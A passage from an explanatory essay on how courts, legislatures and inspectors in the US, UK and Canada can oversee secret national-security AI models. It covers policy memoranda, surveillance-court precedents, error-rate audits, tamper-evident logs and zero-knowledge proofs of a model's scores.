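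If Dolan really is a courier, his employers will learn from the second draft which trips attracted attention, and the next courier will leave his phone on. The government could give the port and the month but not the days, which would protect a little more and still let Dolan remember the auction if he is innocent. If even that would expose a source, the government can drop the secret input and decide again. Without the contact, Dolan scores 13%, and the government would have to let him in.

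## Giving overseers enough to judge the model

A court looks at one flag after someone like Dolan has complained, but overseers have to judge the whole model, including flags that nobody complains about because nobody outside the agency knows they exist. In the United States, overseers include the intelligence committees of Congress, the agencies' inspectors general and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some kinds of surveillance in secret. Most of these people can read classified files, so they don't need a tearline, but they may still be unable to tell whether a model works.

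### What keeps an overseer from judging a model

Overseers sometimes lack access to the information they need. Congress has broad access on paper, but a committee can't ask about a model it has never heard of. The National Security Act requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", with due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Nothing in the act lets an agency withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure.

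Other overseers have access but lack expertise. Suppose a committee staffer gets the full file on site A's model, including the record of 120 confirmed flags out of 150. To see that 80% may overstate how often the model's flags are correct, she has to ask how analysts chose which flags to check. If she is a lawyer with no training in statistics, she might not think to ask, and a higher clearance wouldn't help.

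Nobody can fully explain the output of some models. If the agency replaced site A's model with a large neural network, a statistician could read every weight and still not be able to say exactly why the network flagged a cement works.

An agency can easily present one of these problems as another. If the staffer asks how often the model is wrong and is told that neural networks are hard to explain, her question hasn't been answered, because the agency can count a network's mistakes without explaining how it works. It helps to ask whether the agency's own engineers know the answer. If they do, she needs access to it or someone who can interpret it for her. If they don't, the agency is relying on something it can't explain either, and she should ask what tests justify relying on it.

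### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that secrecy and opaque AI make each other worse. She calls the combination a "double black box" in a 2025 book and an earlier Just Security essay, *The Double Black Box*. Outsiders already struggled to find out whether a secret program was lawful, whether it worked and who was to blame when it failed. With AI, she argues, the officials running the program may not fully understand its decisions themselves. They can now decline to justify a decision by saying that nobody knows the reasons, as well as by saying that the reasons are classified.

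Deeks worries that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, which outsiders with different priorities can correct. She doesn't assume that officials act in bad faith. Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's program on liberty and national security, picks out some of the book's practical examples in her review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025). Government lawyers will struggle to trace a model's training data, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they won't know to investigate it.

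Deeks's main remedy is a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action statute. That statute requires the president to approve each covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that she was still recommending presidential sign-off for high-risk AI in a March 2026 lecture. She also proposes regular reports to Congress, a joint committee on AI with permanent staff, an expert oversight board and a review process inside the executive branch. Foreign allies, technology companies and state governments could also help, because they sometimes see parts of secret programs and the government needs their cooperation. She said of these outside checks, "None of them is perfect, none provides comprehensive oversight."

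The covert action approach would improve access, but it could make the lack of expertise worse. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, who generally can't bring their staff. Without their staff, these leaders are unlikely to find the flaw in a neural network from a description of it. The joint committee would address that problem better because its permanent staff could include people who know how to test a model.

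Patel also points out that notice requirements are designed for separate actions, while a model may run all day in the background. If site A's model scores 10,000 factories every night, Congress can't read a notice about each score. It could instead require a notice when an agency first uses a model for a new purpose, and another when retraining changes more than, say, one flag in twenty, even if the model's purpose stays the same.

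She also doubts that technology companies would be an effective check, since they have been pressing the government to adopt AI and warning against regulation. They may help an inspector who needs to know how a contractor trained a model, but they have little reason to volunteer that the model is bad.

### What the surveillance court's opinions show

Patel concludes that the government could say more about its AI than people commonly assume. Agencies often answer calls for openness by saying that any useful detail would expose sources and methods, but she argues that they have already released this kind of detail about surveillance. Congress requires officials to review the surveillance court's opinions for declassification if they contain a new or significant interpretation of the law. Although the published versions usually have passages blacked out, they have shown the public how some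 programs work and whether agencies followed the rules.

An October 2011 opinion supports her. The court was examining a program in which the NSA collected messages as they crossed the internet's main cables. The agency had reviewed a random sample of 50,440 intercepted transactions by hand. From the results, the court concluded that the program might be collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year, and it found part of the NSA's procedures unconstitutional. The public version gives the sample size, the estimate and the legal reasoning without naming any target. An agency could publish similar figures for a model, such as how many flags it checked at random and how many were wrong.

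The government released that opinion in 2013 under pressure from Edward Snowden's recent leaks about the program and a civil liberties group's lawsuit seeking the opinion. Congress passed the declassification requirement two years later. The opinions also explain programs much better than individual decisions. They describe how the NSA chose targets in general, but not why it chose a particular person. They are therefore good evidence that an agency can publish a model's rules and error rates, but weak evidence that it can publish the reasons for a particular flag.

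Patel would give the court a larger role. Deeks expects the judges to ask about a model's training data and error rates when the government wants to monitor someone. Patel isn't sure they would, and suggests that Congress require the government to provide these facts. She would also have the court review models that pick targets under Section 702, the law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. The government targeted nearly 300,000 people under it in 2024 without an order for each one, but the judges periodically review the program's general rules and could examine the models at the same time.

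Both authors like the idea of an expert board similar to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body inside the executive branch whose members can read classified files. That board's recent history is not encouraging, since President Trump removed three members in January 2025 and left it without a quorum. One of them, the computer scientist Edward Felten, had helped write a leading proposal for using cryptography to check secret algorithms.

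### The American rules since June 2026

President Biden's memorandum NSM-25 gave overseers a list to start from by requiring agencies to inventory their high-impact uses of AI each year (White House, 2024). High-impact uses included systems whose output was "a principal basis" for decisions that could seriously endanger rights, safety or national security. A model that decides whether Dolan enters the country would easily qualify, but an agency could argue that site A's model doesn't, because analysts use its flag only to decide where to look.

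High-impact systems also had to meet minimum standards for testing, data quality, bias, human oversight and monitoring. Agencies sent inventory updates to their own heads and the national security adviser. They didn't have to send the inventory to Congress or the public, although Patel suggested in 2025 that they publish unclassified summaries. The memorandum's minimum standards didn't require agencies to explain individual outputs, so overseers haven't lost a right to those explanations.

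NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. The new memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI respects the law and civil liberties. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four terms, but contains nothing on explanation. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, EPIC complains that agencies get little information on how to protect rights in practice.

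One provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It is meant to protect soldiers from a supplier who interferes with their tools, but it could also help overseers a great deal. If a supplier can update a model overnight, an auditor may spend a month testing a version that has already been replaced.

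NSPM-11 left most of the details to a new governance policy, due within 90 days, by September 3. The drafters are the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for classified systems. No public version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though the policy may exist in a restricted form. A classified annex to the memorandum was also due by September 3.

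The best guide to its contents may be the rules for civilian agencies, which the drafters are supposed to follow where appropriate. Those rules, issued by OMB, keep the category of high-impact AI and require minimum practices for managing its risks. The intelligence agencies are also due to get standard methods for testing and validating AI, which the memorandum requested within 120 days. Separately, ODNI was working on a policy framework in March 2026, but Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) describes the framework's purpose as speeding up adoption.

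For now, the most useful published rules for an auditor are in ICD 505. In it, ODNI requires agencies to audit their AI periodically for performance and compliance, and to ensure their own staff can review and verify the results. An agency's inspector general should be able to get the results under this rule, but a congressional committee has to rely on its general right to be informed.

The directive also requires a central registry of the agencies' models, and ODNI's chief AI officer decides what each entry contains. For site A's model, an overseer would want at least the current version, its purpose, its threshold, its latest test results and the name of whoever approved it. Agencies may put especially sensitive models in separate registries, so she should ask whether any exist before treating the central registry as complete.

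A list of models doesn't necessarily show how they are used, though. The model that finds missile plants could also help choose targets for air strikes, and its entry might stay the same. ICD 505 does require an inventory of restricted uses and of waivers from the minimum safeguards. But those restrictions and safeguards come from NSM-25, so it is unclear what agencies must still list.

Agency staff may use malicious techniques against their own AI only with advance approval from the agency's chief AI officer. This is sensible security, but an internal auditor who wants to try extracting site A's weights needs permission from the official who oversees the model. An agency could avoid the conflict by approving a standard set of attacks once, for every audit. Patel raises a related concern that chief AI officers have to both promote and police AI.

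### Overseers in Britain and Canada

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, examines how British intelligence agencies use AI. It concludes that they appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the technology can probably map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It also finds that the government keeps exempting the agencies from rules that bind others. Because the group had to rely on leaked documents, vague procurement notices and public statements, its report is stronger evidence of how little the public knows than of what the agencies do.

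British data protection law contains one such exemption. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, if an intelligence service processes someone's data and applies the results to them, that person can ask for "the reasoning underlying the processing", which is close to a right to an explanation. But another section removes this right when national security requires it, and a minister can certify that it does. Privacy International argued more broadly in its *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025) that the government had missed chances for nearly a decade to create a legal basis for its use of AI.

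British law gives overseers fairly strong powers of access, although Privacy International describes oversight of intelligence agencies as minimal. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who supervises the agencies' surveillance, can demand documents, information and access to their systems, so an inspector could test a model directly. The commissioner's office also has a panel of scientists that advises on technology and has published an aid for judging whether a use of AI is proportionate. Outsiders still have little way of knowing how often inspectors test models or what they find.

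Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a similarly broad right to information and can see everything the agencies it reviews hold, however secret, except cabinet confidences. In early 2026 it became public that the agency was reviewing how Canada's security services use and govern AI, and that it might inspect some technical systems itself. Inspecting a system would be a much better test than a briefing, in which the service chooses the examples.

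These rights stop at the border. Suppose a Canadian service sends data on a factory to an American model and gets back a score of 91%. The Canadian reviewers can demand the data, the score and any explanation that came with it, but not the weights, which are in the United States. American inspectors can see the weights but may know nothing about how Canada collected the data.

Originator control can block overseers even when the material is in their own country. If a service counts its overseer as a third party, it can refuse to show the overseer anything that came from abroad unless the foreign supplier agrees. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected this practice in 2020 in a case about the country's foreign intelligence service. It held that the law must prevent this "third-party rule" from obstructing oversight, and that the service should arrange its agreements with partners to allow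 for that oversight. The ruling helps German overseers read foreign material, but it doesn't help them publish it.

Overseers in different countries could each check the part they can see. Five European oversight bodies, including those of the Netherlands and Norway, warned in a joint statement in 2018 that international data sharing could leave a gap between their separate investigations. For the factory, the Canadian reviewers could confirm that the Canadian service collected the data lawfully, the American inspectors could confirm that the model works on data of that kind, and the two would exchange only their conclusions. They could miss a problem that arises only when the data and the model are combined, for example if the Canadian service counts trucks per day and the American model was built for trucks per week.

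### Checks that need no released reasons

An overseer can learn a lot about a model without anyone publishing the reasons for its flags. If she has a clearance, she can start by running test cases. To see whether birthplace affects the results of Dolan's model, she could take 300 real travelers' records, change only the birthplace and run them again. If no result changes, she can be 95% confident that the change would affect fewer than 1% of similar travelers.

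That test proves very little if birthplace isn't an input, because changing it can't affect the output. The model might still infer birthplace from the countries a traveler phones or the airports he uses. She would need to change those too, in realistic combinations, which takes someone who knows both statistics and travel. She should also mix her test cases into the model's ordinary work, because if the agency gives her a separate copy to test, she can't be sure it is the version in use.

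Error rates for different groups reveal problems that single cases don't. In this invented example, the model screens travelers from two countries.

| | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| Travelers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Couriers among them | 40 | 10 |
| Couriers the model flags | 32 | 8 |
| Innocent travelers the model flags | 50 | 50 |
| Share of couriers it catches | 80% | 80% |
| Share of innocent travelers it flags | 0.5% | 0.5% |
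| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 14% |

A flag on someone from country Q is much more likely to be wrong, even though the model looks fair when the overseer compares the share of couriers it catches or the share of innocent travelers it flags. This happens because a smaller share of Q's travelers are couriers, so innocent travelers make up more of its flags. When two groups contain different shares of couriers, no imperfect model can make all three rates equal across them. The overseer can't leave the choice of which rates to equalize to an engineer, because it is a decision about which mistakes the government is willing to make.

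In real life she wouldn't know the second row of the table. She can check all 82 flags from country P and find that 32 are right. To find the eight couriers the model missed, she would have to search the 9,918 travelers it didn't flag, and a random sample of 500 would probably contain none of them. An agency that reports the share of couriers its model catches should therefore have to show how it got that number. It should also be reluctant to publish the number, since couriers would learn from a figure of 80% that one in five gets through. The share of flags that are right is easier to measure and safer to release.

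The overseer can use logs to check the officials who review the model's flags, as well as the model. If an official confirmed 995 of the last 1,000 flags, most of them within 20 seconds, he is probably approving whatever the model produces. By contrast, the European officials who reviewed hits in passenger data rejected at least five out of six. The overseer can see such a pattern in the logged times and decisions without opening any traveler's file.

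A log is only good evidence if nobody can change it without being detected. One simple protection uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry changes every later hash. If the overseer writes down the latest hash every Friday, she can detect a later change to Tuesday's entry because the log will no longer match her copy. This method can't detect an entry that the agency never made, so she should also compare the log with the reports that went out.

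Accreditation lets overseers without technical staff rely on someone else's tests. In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a pilot program to accredit AI models that interpret satellite and aerial images, using a standard method of evaluation. But accreditation covers only the version and conditions that the examiners tested. A model that recognizes missile launchers in the desert may do badly in snow. The agency also uses such models heavily, so outside overseers should be able to see the failures as well as the passes.

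### Proving a score without showing the model

Some overseers, such as the Canadian reviewers of an American score, will never see the model. Cryptography can give them limited assurance. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Felten and five colleagues proposed using such proofs to show that a government applies the same secret rules to everyone.

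The agency first commits to its model by publishing a code that locks in the weights without revealing them. For each flag, it also commits to the inputs, then publishes the score with a proof that the committed weights and inputs produce it. An overseer can check the proof on an ordinary computer. If the agency secretly changes a weight to get the score it wants, the proof fails.

Site A's model is simple enough to show part of the mathematics. In tenths, the baseline and the four shares of the score are -40, 16, 12, 24 and 11. To lock in a number m, the agency chooses a random number r, which it keeps secret, and publishes

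C = g^m × h^r

where g and h are large public numbers and all the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. Because r is random, C on its own reveals nothing about m. The agency also can't pretend later that C contained a different number, as long as nobody can work out which power of g gives h.

When the overseer multiplies the five published codes together, the powers add up. The result is g^23 × h^R, where R is the sum of the agency's five random numbers. The agency then reveals R and the total, 23. She calculates g^23 × h^R and compares it with her product. If they match, she knows that the hidden numbers add up to 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 91%. She learns nothing else about the phones' share, and doesn't need to know that the model uses phones.

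A dishonest agency could still have invented five numbers with the right total, so a complete proof has to show that each share is a committed weight multiplied by a committed measurement, for example that the phones' 2.4 is 0.4 times six. Modern tools can do this for far more complicated models by turning the calculation into a long list of additions and multiplications and proving each one correct. This is much slower than running the model.

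*ExpProof* (2025), by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, measured how long it takes to prove an explanation as well as a score. It adapted the explanation tool LIME so that a company could prove it had run the tool honestly on its committed model. For small neural networks, a proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes long. At a minute and a half per proof, one server could prove about 960 explanations a day. Proofs take longer for larger models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters.

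The proof shows that LIME ran correctly, but the explanation may still be unfaithful because LIME's simple model may be a poor match for the real one. A proven explanation can also reveal as much as any other. If LIME's output ranks the phones first, the owner of site A learns about them whether or not a proof comes with it.

These proofs also can't show that a model is right or lawful. If the agency commits to a mistyped phone number, the proof confirms that the model processed the wrong number correctly. A proof would not have caught the FBI agent's mistake in Rahinah Ibrahim's case. It also doesn't show that the agency had the right to collect the phone data, or that the agency isn't using a second model it never committed to.

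An inspector general who can open the files doesn't need this cryptography to check a score. She can keep a hash of the approved model, compare it with the hash of the one in use, and rerun site A's inputs. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the effort when the overseer isn't allowed to do that. The Canadian reviewers could use one to confirm that their country's data produced the 91%, and that the Americans had used the same version of the model their own inspectors tested.
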